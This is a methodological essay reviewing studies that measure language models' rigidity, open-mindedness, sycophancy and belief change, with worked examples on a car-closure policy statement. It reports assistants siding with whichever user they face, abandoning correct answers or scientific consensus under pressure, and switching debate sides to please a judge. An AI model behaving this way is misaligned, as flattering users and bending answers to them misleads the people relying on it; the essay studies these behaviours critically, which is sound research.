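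The three axes also don't combine easily into a total. Krug describes them as orthogonal, or independent of one another, but across these three models, openness and identity threat response rise together as inertia falls. Three models are too few to settle whether the axes are independent. Total rigidity is the length of the vector formed by the three scores, so a higher score on any axis raises it, including openness. GPT-4o gets the highest total even though it held its positions least firmly.

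Krug also argues, based on three more models, that training on human feedback makes models rigid. Llama 2 13B Chat, which had a lot of this training, scored 0.270 before any attempt to reduce its rigidity. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.247. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 0.314, although Krug describes it as having low rigidity. GPT-OSS-20B is also a poor stand-in for a model without this training, because OpenAI released it as an assistant that reasons before answering. To isolate the effect of the training, one would have to compare the same model before and after it.

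### When style passes for openness

Longer answers have more room for other perspectives, so a score can rise with length alone. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) built an index of the complexity of written decision problems and found that it correlated with word count at 0.91, and at 0.86 after controlling for each problem's intended complexity. Krug's main illustration has a similar weakness, because the reply the judge rated flexible had over 8,900 characters and the one it rated defensive had 3,400. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking every model for the same number of words.

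The role a writer plays also affects how humble the text sounds. In *Chrysalis*, people either learned from an AI tutor or taught an AI pupil. A model classified 24.2% of their messages as intellectually humble when they were learning and 10.1% when they were teaching. Teachers have less occasion to say that they don't understand, so the lower rate presumably doesn't mean that people became more dogmatic when they taught. A model prompted to act as a helper may likewise write more humbly than the same model prompted to act as an expert reviewer.

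Trained hedging is harder to remove. Developers often want assistants to acknowledge several sides of political questions. A model can learn the phrases for this without becoming any more likely to change its advice, much as the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues studied learned to sound hesitant.

One check on a judge's openness scores is to have it score replies to settled questions too. Suppose it gives the model's answers on car policy an average of 2.4 out of 3 for openness, and its answers on whether Paris is in France an average of 2.2. Then almost all of the apparent openness comes from the model's writing habits. Another check is to have someone delete the hedges from a closed answer but keep every reason and condition. If the score changes when "perhaps" and "I think" disappear, the judge was scoring polite wording.

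With a good rubric, a researcher can establish that the open answer gives falling takings as a reason to let the cars back in. But to find out whether the model would change its advice, the researcher has to show it a year of falling takings and ask again.

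## Scoring rigidity by challenging the model

In a challenge experiment, the researcher records the model's position, gives it a reason to change that position, such as figures showing a year of falling takings, and asks again. The difference between the two answers is not enough to score rigidity, because the model may have changed its answer by chance or deferred to the person who presented the figures. And if the figures are weak evidence, the model should not have changed its position at all.

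### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose the model's average on the car statement falls from 3.85 to 3.25 after a counterargument. In another set of conversations, the researcher asks the question twice with nothing in between, and the average falls from 3.85 to 3.75. Then

net change = (3.25 − 3.85) − (3.75 − 3.85) = −0.50.

She needs this control most if she challenges only the conversations that began with a 4 or 5. Some of those answers were high by chance, so their average would tend to fall when she asked again, even without a challenge.

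Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, ran a control of this kind. Six models rated their confidence in a religious or scientific belief from 1 to 7. They then rated it again, supposing that a trusted expert who shared the belief had called its mechanism either "unknown" or "a mystery". When the models answered in the role of real survey participants, "a mystery" lowered confidence in the scientific beliefs by between 1.01 and 1.58 points. Guan also asked three of the models a second time without mentioning an expert, and their confidence changed by between −0.13 and +0.11 points, so repetition explains very little of the drop.

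Asking twice does not control for everything, because any added text can change how a model answers. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of its replies. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even if it gave the same number for each side.

Refusals can make a model seem to move the wrong way. Suppose a model supports closure in 15% of replies, opposes it in 5% and refuses in 80%. After reading arguments against closure, it supports closure in 20% and opposes it in 80%. Support has risen by 5 points, even though opposition has risen by 75. Triedman and Shmatikov found backward shifts on 26 issues for Claude Opus 4 and attribute their frequency to the model's refusals. Researchers can guard against this by adding a control with balanced arguments and reporting refusals separately.

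### Separating the reasons from the person who gives them

A user who writes "I hate this idea, and it will ruin the shops" gives the model both an opinion to please and a reason to consider. To separate their effects, the researcher can vary them independently. A user who opposes closure might, for instance, pass on an article in favour of it and ask for comments. These are invented averages on the five-point scale:

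| | Article for closure | Article against closure |
|---|---|---|
| User favours closure | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| User opposes closure | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The model's answer moves by 0.8 when the article changes, whichever side the user is on. It also moves by 0.6 when the user's opinion changes, whichever article the model reads, and this second shift is sycophancy.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) used a simpler design in which simulated users argued both sides of 38 topics with 13 assistants. The topics, all in Brazilian Portuguese, ranged from the death penalty and a wealth tax to vaccine safety. For each topic, one user agreed with a claim such as "Euthanasia should be legal", one disagreed, and one was undecided. Each user had two five-turn conversations with the assistant, one in which the user kept pressing for the assistant's opinion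 and one in which the user debated the topic without ever asking for it.

A judge model labelled the assistant's last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, neutral or refusing. The three labels for a topic, one per user, then put the assistant in one of nine classes:

| Class | Labels across the three users |
|---|---|
| Agree | Agrees with the claim all three times |
| Leaning agree | Agrees twice, and is neutral or refuses once |
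| Disagree | Disagrees all three times |
| Leaning disagree | Disagrees twice, and is neutral or refuses once |
| Neutral | Neutral all three times |
| Refusal | Refuses all three times |
| Sycophant | Agrees with the user who agrees, and disagrees with the user who disagrees |
| Contrarian | Disagrees with the user who agrees, and agrees with the user who disagrees |
| Inconsistent | Any other combination |

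(For the sycophant and contrarian classes, the answer to the undecided user does not matter.)

The median assistant was a sycophant on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on 78.9% in debate. The assistants varied widely:

| Assistant | Sycophant when asked for its opinion | Sycophant in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
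| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |

The paper describes debate as raising sycophancy two- to threefold, but the medians differ by a factor of 1.6, and sycophancy more than doubled only in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Part of the rise may come from the scoring. In debates, the judge looked at whether the assistant conceded the user's arguments or pushed back, but an assistant can concede that closure hurts some shops and still favour it.

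The design also cannot fully justify the label "sycophant", because users always argued for the opinion they stated. On a topic with good arguments on both sides, an assistant that hears only one side might reasonably lean towards it. But this does not justify the responses of some assistants that also gave way to users who argued against the scientific consensus on vaccine safety and evolution.

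A follow-up experiment suggests that the quality of the arguments did matter. Nogueira and colleagues took 200 cases in which an assistant had supported or opposed a claim when talking to the undecided user, and had three models argue the opposite side. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, reversed the assistant's position 71.0% of the time, and even the weakest, Sabiazinho-4, did so 58.6% of the time. If the assistants had only been deferring to the user, the arguer's skill should have made no difference.

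When the assistants started out neutral, the same two arguers won 83.6% and 77.3% of the time. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that skill matters mainly when there is an existing opinion to overcome. The evidence for this is weak. The gap between the arguers was 12 points when there was an existing opinion and 6 when there wasn't, and with samples of 110 to 200 conversations, the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance.

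The number of turns also affects the result. In a sample of conversations that the judge scored after every turn, the assistant's first reply matched the user's side 22% of the time when the user asked for its opinion and 41% of the time in debate. By the fifth turn, these figures were 71% and 78%. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how firm it is if one challenges it once and the other challenges it five times.

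Individual labels are noisy too. When Nogueira and colleagues reran 148 conversations with identical settings, only 79.1% received the same label. An assistant's averages are much more reliable than its class on any one topic.

### How far a belief should move

Even a change that owes nothing to the user is not a measure of rigidity, because it depends on the strength of the argument as well as on the model. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, describe a change of belief as

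v′ = v + λa,

where v is the strength of the belief before the argument, v′ is its strength afterwards, a is the force of the argument and λ is the model's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. If a belief falls from 5 to 3.5, a strong argument (a = −3) may have met a half-open mind (λ = 0.5), or a weak one (a = −1.5) may have met a fully open mind (λ = 1). The change reveals only the product of the two. To find λ, the researcher needs to know how far the argument should have moved the belief.

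For factual claims, the rules of probability can determine how far a model's credence should move. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.70 that closing a city centre to cars cuts air pollution there. It then reads that pollution did not fall in one city after closure. Suppose also that this result would occur in 20% of cities if the claim were true and in 60% if it were false, which makes it three times as likely if the claim is false. The odds on the claim should then fall from 7:3 to 7:9, which is a credence of 7/16, or about 0.44.

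If the model stops at 0.60, the researcher can compare its shift with the warranted one in log-odds, the logit scale that Smolin and Wilder used:

share of warranted shift = (logit(0.70) − logit(0.60)) / ln 3 = (0.847 − 0.405) / 1.099 = 0.40.

The model has made 40% of the warranted shift. A model that stayed at 0.70 would score 0, one that fell to 0.44 would score 1, and one that fell to 0.20 would score 2.0, because it moved twice as far as it should have.

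Raw change would rank some models in the wrong order. If a second model falls from 0.95 to 0.90 after the same evidence, it has moved 5 points, compared with the first model's 10. But it has made 68% of the warranted shift, so it is less rigid than the first.

The calculation assumes that the model accepts the 20% and 60% figures. If the model treats the report as possibly fake, its credence should change less. The researcher can therefore ask the model for its own estimates of the two figures and check whether its new credence follows from them.

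If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the warranted shift is zero. Bad arguments often have a much larger effect than they should. *Who Flips?* (2026) had seven frontier models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged their correct answers with a coherent argument for a wrong option, without overt social pressure. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 97.3% of the correct answers flipped.

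Someone who was only 55% sure of a correct answer might reasonably switch after reading a good argument for another option. But a model that switches 97% of the time seems to switch just because it was given an argument. A scale that counted every change as open-mindedness would rate this model as very open-minded.

The policy itself, unlike the factual claims behind it, has no figure like the 0.44, because how strongly falling takings count against closure depends on how much someone values shopkeepers' income. An appeal to fairness for people who can't walk far is not an observation, so nobody can say how much more likely it would be if closure were wrong.

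### Predicting the update from the starting belief

One way round this is to look for a pattern in many updates instead of judging each one. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will make her more confident already has a reason to be more confident today. A rational person's credence may therefore move a lot, but she can't predict the direction in advance. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If b is the starting credence and Δb is the change, then

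E[Δb | b] = 0,

which means that the average change is zero at every starting credence.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this with a regression across many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε.

Their score, M, is the estimate of the slope β₁, which equals the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b. If the average change is zero at every starting credence, the covariance is zero, and M should be zero apart from sampling error. A positive M means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model tends to move towards the side it already favoured. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

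Suppose two models start with the same credences in four claims and then think them over:

| Starting credence | Model A afterwards | Model B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Model A's credences have all moved away from the middle, and its M is 0.20. Model B's credences have moved further on every claim, but their starting values do not predict the direction they moved, and its M is 0.

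He and colleagues applied the score to six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, and value questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, and a judge model, GPT-4o, assigned a number to the belief after each step.

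With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for value questions. At the value-question average, two opinions that start 0.4 apart would drift about 0.04 further apart with each step of reasoning. In debates on value questions, M averaged about 0.07 but was statistically significant in only 4 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 for step-by-step reasoning. Debate may reduce the drift or only make it harder to measure.

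Higher M scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, which is some evidence that M measures a fault in reasoning. He and colleagues could not establish the same link for paper decisions, and value questions have no correct answers to check against. In a less encouraging test, they told the models to argue only for their existing belief. This should produce a lot of entrenchment, but the average M on value questions rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. Either the models were already arguing almost entirely for their own side, or the score is not very sensitive on such questions.

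It is also unclear whether the score describes the belief of GPT-4o or of the model that wrote the reasoning. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own probability as an independent observer who had read the reasoning so far. A one-sided text could therefore raise the score by persuading GPT-4o, regardless of what probability the model that wrote it would have given.

The score also fails to detect two problems. A model that never changes its mind has Δb = 0 for every question, so its M is 0, the same as a perfect reasoner's. A model that raises every credence by 0.05 also has an M of 0, although its updates are completely predictable. A researcher can detect the second model by checking the average change, but to detect the first, she has to present evidence that should change its mind. He et al. studied only the models' own reasoning, with no new outside evidence.

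### Counting reversals

*MILLSTONE* measures how outside arguments affect a model's opinions when no user takes a side. It covers 107 disputed issues from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, from gun control to whether golf is a sport, with 517 arguments for and 498 against. The prompt asks a neutral question, so a change in the answer is hard to attribute to sycophancy.

Triedman and Shmatikov call a model open-minded on an issue if one set of arguments leads it to one side and another set leads it to the other. To measure how open-minded it is, they first ask the question with no arguments, then add arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Each time the majority answer reverses, they add the change in the share of replies to the score, multiplied by 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced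 one. They divide the total by 9 and multiply by 100.

For the car statement, the invented results might look like this:

| Arguments in the prompt | Replies that favour closure | Majority reverses? | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | | |
| Only against | 15% | Yes | 1 × 0.60 = 0.60 |
| Three against, one for | 30% | Yes | 2 × 0.45 = 0.90 |
| Balanced | 60% | No | 0 |
| Three for, one against | 90% | No | 0 |
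| Only for | 95% | No | 0 |

The score is 1.50 / 9 × 100 = 16.7.

The real scores on the full set ranged from 5.19 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.14 for Claude Opus 4. These look very low because a model could reach 100 only by reversing its position every time, even when all the arguments supported it. A model that always followed the majority of the arguments, and kept its view when they were balanced, could score at most 33. The weights are odd, since a reversal counts most after balanced arguments, which give the model the least reason to reverse. The score also counts only reversals, so a fall in support from 55% to 45% adds to it but a fall from 95% to 55% does not.

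The paper's formula also differs from its example. As written, the formula compares the share of replies on the winning side before and after the challenge, so a reversal from 100% support to 100% opposition would count as no change. The example compares support before with support after, as the table above does.

The individual results are more informative than the total. When the prompt contained only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, all of Llama 3.1 405B's replies opposed the law. When the prompt also included a single supporting argument, only 6.7% opposed it. One argument seems unlikely to deserve that much weight against the others. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would have called the model either completely persuadable or nearly immovable, depending on the prompt.

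### Changes in what a model says and does

In *MILLSTONE*, the model reads a few arguments and answers once. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied longer exposure and recorded actions as well as opinions. In some tests, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and possibly unsafe requests, or one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did online research, and then answered survey questions.

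To measure actions, the researchers gave the model a task in which each available choice implied a side. Someone who supports veganism, for example, might be expected to book a vegan restaurant. A judge model decided which side the action reflected. The table gives the share of cases in which the model changed sides:

| Model | Statements, after debate | Actions, after debate | Statements, after reading | Actions, after reading |
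|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's stated views after debate were about as firm as GPT-OSS-120B's and much firmer than GPT-5's, but its actions changed sides as often as GPT-5's. In tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most changes in stated views came in the early rounds of persuasion, while changes in actions kept growing as the conversation went on. A short challenge that records only opinions would miss these changes in actions.

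Half the debate questions concerned unsafe requests that one model had agreed to help with and the other had refused. A model that keeps refusing in such a debate may be following its safety training, which we would not normally call dogmatism. The debate figures are therefore weaker evidence about political opinions than the reading figures are.

Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement from 0 to 100. They rescaled each change so that movement away from the initial side is always positive:

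rescaled change = s × (rating after − rating before),

where s is +1 if the first rating is below 50 and −1 if it is above 50. A fall from 70 to 55 on the car statement gives −1 × (55 − 70) = +15. A fall from 30 to 20 gives +1 × (20 − 30) = −10, because the model has become more opposed to something it already opposed. By this measure, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points against its initial position after debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 moved 19.1.

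Rescaling lets researchers average over topics where models start on different sides, but it makes noise look like persuasion. Suppose an unchallenged model answers 40 or 60 at random, with equal chances. Whether its first rating is 40 or 60, its second will average 50. The rescaled change will therefore average +10, as if the model had moved 10 points against its own position. To correct for this, researchers have to subtract the rescaled change found in conversations without a challenge.

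The reading experiments also tested whether models were responding to relevant arguments. Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the survey topic. Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts without those sentences, and it did so equally often after reading only those sentences. This suggests that the model can pick up a text's general outlook without reading its case on the topic, although the test covered only ten topics.

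### Firmness is not sincerity

Some researchers decide whether a model really holds a view by testing how well the view resists argument. In *Testing Conviction*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) gave 12 models the 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test. They recorded each model's stance, then presented the statement again with a supporting argument or a counterargument written by another model. They called a stance "true left" or "true right" if it stayed the same, and "performative left" or "performative right" if it changed.

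Eight of the models leaned left overall and four leaned right. The left-leaning models changed their stance on 52% of topics and the right-leaning ones on 42%. A model's overall leaning was a poor predictor of its stance on individual topics, since the left-leaning models took a right-wing stance on 27.6% of them. A single rigidity score per model would have hidden most of this variation.

Kabir and colleagues then checked whether stances that gave way were ones the model had been unsure of from the start. They sampled 20 replies to each statement without any argument, grouped replies with the same meaning, and computed the semantic entropy:

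SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. If ten replies favour closing city centres and ten oppose it, estimating the probabilities from these counts gives an entropy of 0.69. If the split is 19 to 1, it is 0.20. For the model with the clearest result, a randomly chosen unstable stance had higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one 78% of the time. Repeated sampling can therefore give some warning that a stance will not last, but many stances will still be misjudged.

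This evidence doesn't justify the labels "true" and "performative". A model that changes its stance in response to a good argument would count as performative, while one that ignores every argument would count as sincere. A later version of the paper uses "stable" and "unstable", which describe what Kabir and colleagues measured.

The researchers also told the models to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. On 95% of topics, the most consistent model never took stable stances on opposite sides in different roles. Further training disrupted stances more. After the researchers trained three left-leaning models to prefer right-wing answers, one Llama model passed the same test on 84.2% of topics, but the other two passed on only 57.9% and 52.6%. Stability under argument is therefore some evidence that a stance will survive a change of role, but weaker evidence that it will survive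 retraining.

A simple way to check a rigidity score is to make a model more or less rigid on purpose and see whether the score changes accordingly. Bilgin and colleagues did this with three models, using a "belief box", a part of the prompt that lists the model's beliefs and rates the strength of each from 1 to 5. They also told each model how open-minded to be, on a five-level scale, and presented arguments against its beliefs about 46 ethical cases. The models changed their beliefs more often when told to be more open-minded, as they should if the challenge measures openness.

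A questionnaire was less successful. On the open-mindedness scale of a personality test, Llama 3.3 scored higher than Phi-4 at the two highest levels (71.67 and 71.33, compared with 53.33 and 56.00), but Phi-4 changed its beliefs more often at both. This may be partly because the scale also covers imagination and an interest in art, which have little to do with accepting counterarguments.

In a further test, one model held the better-supported view and debated up to four others that held the opposite view, with every model set to the highest level of open-mindedness. On the ethical cases, Phi-4 gave up its belief in 35.2% of debates with one opponent and 47.0% with four. Llama's rate fell from 15.2% to 8.3%, and GPT-4o mini almost never changed its view. The same instruction therefore produced very different behaviour across models, and adding opponents had no consistent effect. Because the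 experimenters wrote the beliefs into the prompt, the results show how models defend an assigned position, which may differ from how they defend one they give by default.

### When the scale leaves no room to move

If a model starts at 1 on a confidence scale from 1 to 7, a challenge cannot lower its score, and the researcher may mistake this floor effect for firmness. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale.

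In Guan's study of spiritual and scientific testimony, the models initially reported low confidence in religious beliefs when they answered as themselves, with averages from 2.10 to 3.38, compared with 5.48 to 6.07 for scientific beliefs. Depending on the model, 14% to 77% of the religious ratings were already 1 or 2 before the expert spoke. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, a model with an average of 2.10 can fall by at most 1.10 points, while one with an average of 6 can fall by 5. A smaller drop for religion could mean that the model tolerates mystery in religion, or only that its rating had little room to fall.

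When the models answered in the participant roles, their confidence in religious beliefs started at 5.08 to 5.49, close to the human average of 5.39, so it had room to fall. Being told that the mechanism was "a mystery" still changed their religious confidence by only −0.25 to +0.09, while their scientific confidence fell by more than a point. People's confidence fell by 0.61 for religion and 1.13 for science. A floor effect therefore doesn't fully explain why the models' confidence fell more for science than for religion, at least when they answer as these participants.

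Measures based on the share of replies have the same limitation. In *MILLSTONE*, 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue started with at least 95% of replies on one side, so arguments for that side could raise its share by at most 5 percentage points. In the reading experiments by Geng and colleagues, about 22% of GPT-5's initial survey answers were conservative, so progressive texts could convert at most 22% of the answers, while conservative texts could convert as many as 78%. A larger shift after conservative reading would therefore not show that conservative arguments persuade the model more.

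Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing statements on which the model starts near the middle of the scale, and by challenging it from both directions. For factual claims, it also helps to express credences in log-odds, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 is large in log-odds but hardly visible in percentages. Researchers should also report how many answers started at either end of the scale.

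Changing the setting can give scores room to move, but it may also change whose view the researcher measures. In another of Guan's experiments, models judged natural and spiritual explanations of events in an invented village. The source of each explanation had forecast the river level correctly in either 18 or 10 of 20 weeks. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit for natural explanations but almost no extra credit for spiritual ones, whose starting scores were between 0 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Guan then told the models to answer as lifelong villagers in a place where people took spirits to exist, which raised the starting scores well above the floor. Four of those five models still gave little extra credit for spiritual explanations, but the fifth now treated the two kinds of explanation alike. For that model, the floor may have caused the original result,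 or the villager it played may have had different views about spirits.

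## Checking scores against what the model does

A stance score may lack predictive validity even if the model's stance stays the same under new wordings, reversed options and a series of counterarguments. To test predictive validity, researchers have to compare the score with something the model does outside the questionnaire.

### Setting up the comparison

She needs a task in which a view on cars should matter, such as advising twenty invented councils that are considering closure. Before running it, she writes down her prediction that models that agree more with the car statement will recommend closure more often, because once she has seen the results, she could probably explain either direction. She then gives each model the task in fresh conversations that don't include its questionnaire answers, and passes the advice to scorers who haven't seen those answers.

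Suppose six models give these results (invented numbers):

| Model | Mean on the car statement | Councils advised to close | Rank on the statement | Rank on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4.2 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3.9 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3.4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 3.1 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The two measures use different scales, so she compares the ranks with Spearman's correlation,

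ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. Here the squared differences total 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. That looks encouraging, but two unrelated orders of six models would produce a correlation at least this high about 15% of the time.

More models would help, but there are only a few dozen to choose from and many are close relatives. With 16 unrelated models, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. As Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out, models share training data and methods, so they are not independent draws. Suppose the 16 models come from five developers, an average of 3.2 each, and the scores of models from the same developer correlate at 0.5. They then carry roughly as much information as

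16 / (1 + (3.2 − 1) × 0.5) = 7.6

independent models, and the interval widens to about −0.7 to 0.7.

Models from different developers can also be alike, which leaves few differences for a questionnaire to predict. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that 20 models from ten providers had similar preferences among questions and work tasks, even though each model had to carry out the tasks it chose.

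The researcher can avoid part of this problem by studying only one model. She could ask it about forty transport policies and check whether it recommends the ones it said it supported. This would show whether the questionnaire predicts that model's advice, but not whether it can rank different models.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung and colleagues compared 17 models on three questionnaires that psychologists had validated in people, and paired each with a task that resembles ordinary use:

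| Questionnaire | Task | What raises the task score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, 22 items | Reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Words that stereotype each sex, counted from five word lists |
| Racism, 8 items | Neighbourhood recommendations in ten American cities | Recommending better-off areas to white users than to Black users |
| Morality, 30 items on five moral foundations | Advice on 227 dilemmas | Advice that upholds the foundation in question, such as loyalty or purity |

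They first checked reliability, testing 150 people as well as the models on both the original items and reworded versions. They analysed the answers of the 144 people who passed the attention checks. Most models were within the human range for consistency, though four fell below it on the racism test in at least one of five runs. The range excluded only extreme outliers, so passing was not difficult. Llama 3.3 70B passed on the sexism test even though it gave the same answer to only 41% of the reworded items.

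Reversing the answer options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism test.

The questionnaire scores nevertheless correlated with one another as theory predicts. Sexism scores correlated positively with racism scores (0.47), as did respect for authority with benevolent sexism (0.43), while concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0 to 0.78, so even this agreement is uncertain.

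One model did not follow the task instructions well enough, so the comparison with behaviour covered the other 16. For sexism and racism, the correlations between questionnaire and task scores were negative, ranging from weak to strong. For the moral foundations, they were negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score on the questionnaire but the highest score for stereotyped language in its letters.

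### How tests can agree with one another and miss the behaviour

Scores on two questionnaires will correlate if anything influences both. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a shared tendency with a variance of 0.47 and influences unique to that test with a variance of 0.53. The scores then correlate at 0.47, whatever the shared tendency is. It could be prejudice, or it could be skill at spotting the answer people would approve of, which does not affect how the model words a reference letter.

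In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to well-being. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. Models at one end more readily claimed feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other tended to give socially desirable answers.

That description is incomplete, because six human-rated properties of the items explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the items were related to the dimension. The method also made a shared dimension easier to find, because it summarised each questionnaire by the main way the models' answers differed rather than by the trait the questionnaire was written to measure. Still, when two tests agree, researchers should ask whether the tests cover the same subject or the models only answered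 both in the same way.

Jung and colleagues suggest that safety training may also contribute to the mismatch. An item such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger that training because it asks for an opinion on a sensitive subject, which a request for a reference letter does not do.

### Questionnaire answers and likely replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared questionnaire scores with the replies a model is likely to write. They gave eight open models a long and a short questionnaire on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power, and a long and a short one on the Big Five personality traits. For the comparison, they used a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies.

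The makers of the dataset had asked 681 people how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and had given them the short questionnaires as well. If people who valued benevolence tended to identify with a reply, the reply counted towards benevolence. A model's score for a value c was then

score(c) = average of ln P(reply | query) over all replies tagged with c,

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole reply.

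On average, the long and short questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values (a correlation of 0.74) and traits (0.77). The reply scores correlated much less with the questionnaires, at about 0.3 for values and between 0.11 and 0.26 for traits. Models varied widely, however. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the four correlations between replies and questionnaires ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, whereas for Gemma 3 27B the two trait correlations were −0.50 and −0.80.

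Song and colleagues also asked the models which value or trait each item measured. The models answered well for questionnaire items, with average F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.84, but scored only 0.10 for the replies. A phrase like "has a forgiving nature" shows that the item is about agreeableness, so a model can answer all such items alike without being forgiving in conversation.

Personas had a similar effect. When the models answered as an elderly or left-wing person, for example, their questionnaire scores mostly shifted in the way real groups differ. But the shifts in their reply scores had, on average, almost no similarity to those human differences (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1).

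The reply score also has faults. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long replies tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a reply of 50 tokens scores −34.7 and one of 60 tokens scores −41.6. The published formula does not correct for length, so a value could rank low because its replies are long. The tagging rule also accepts strong negative correlations, and the formula as written does not reverse them, so a reply that benevolent people reject could raise a model's benevolence score.

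These faults could explain another of the study's findings, that replies tagged with the same value scored no more alike than replies grouped at random. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have no stable underlying values, but a measure that mostly picked up length and phrasing would give the same result.

### Personality and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 instruction-tuned models on the Big Five and on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses and pursue goals. They then measured behaviour in five ways:

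- how many cards a model turned over in a gambling game
- how strongly it linked social groups with good or bad attributes
- whether its confidence matched its accuracy
- whether it gave the same confidence when it reviewed an answer
- whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma to agree with a user

The expected directions came from research on people, in which, for example, those with better self-regulation take fewer risks. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The largest models did somewhat better. GPT-4o's links ran in the expected direction 68% of the time and Qwen3 235B's 82%, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

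Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had little consistent effect on how often it gave in to the user.

Some of the near-chance results may be due more to the analysis than to the questionnaires. For each model, Han and colleagues related trait scores to behaviour across repeated runs with different prompts and temperatures. A model with steady traits gets nearly the same scores in every run, which leaves almost no variation to relate to its behaviour. The test could therefore fail to detect a link between traits and behaviour in exactly the models whose personalities are most stable.

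The study also expects the relationships to run in particular directions, which predictive validity does not require. If models with high self-regulation scores reliably took *more* risks, the questionnaire would be a good predictor of risk-taking in models, but the study would count this as a mismatch. The persona experiment avoids the first problem, because the instruction changed the questionnaire scores a lot and behaviour hardly changed with them.

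### Evidence that measured stances carry over

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a link between a model's measured stance and its success in argument. They asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They kept only the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when they reworded the question. The models then debated one another in front of a judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

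Four models each argued both sides of every debate question, and all were more persuasive on the side that matched their measured belief. When the researchers let a model choose its side and said nothing about the judge, it rarely chose against its measured belief, which is modest evidence that the belief score predicts what a model does on a new request. When they described a judge who leaned against that belief, the model often switched to the judge's side.

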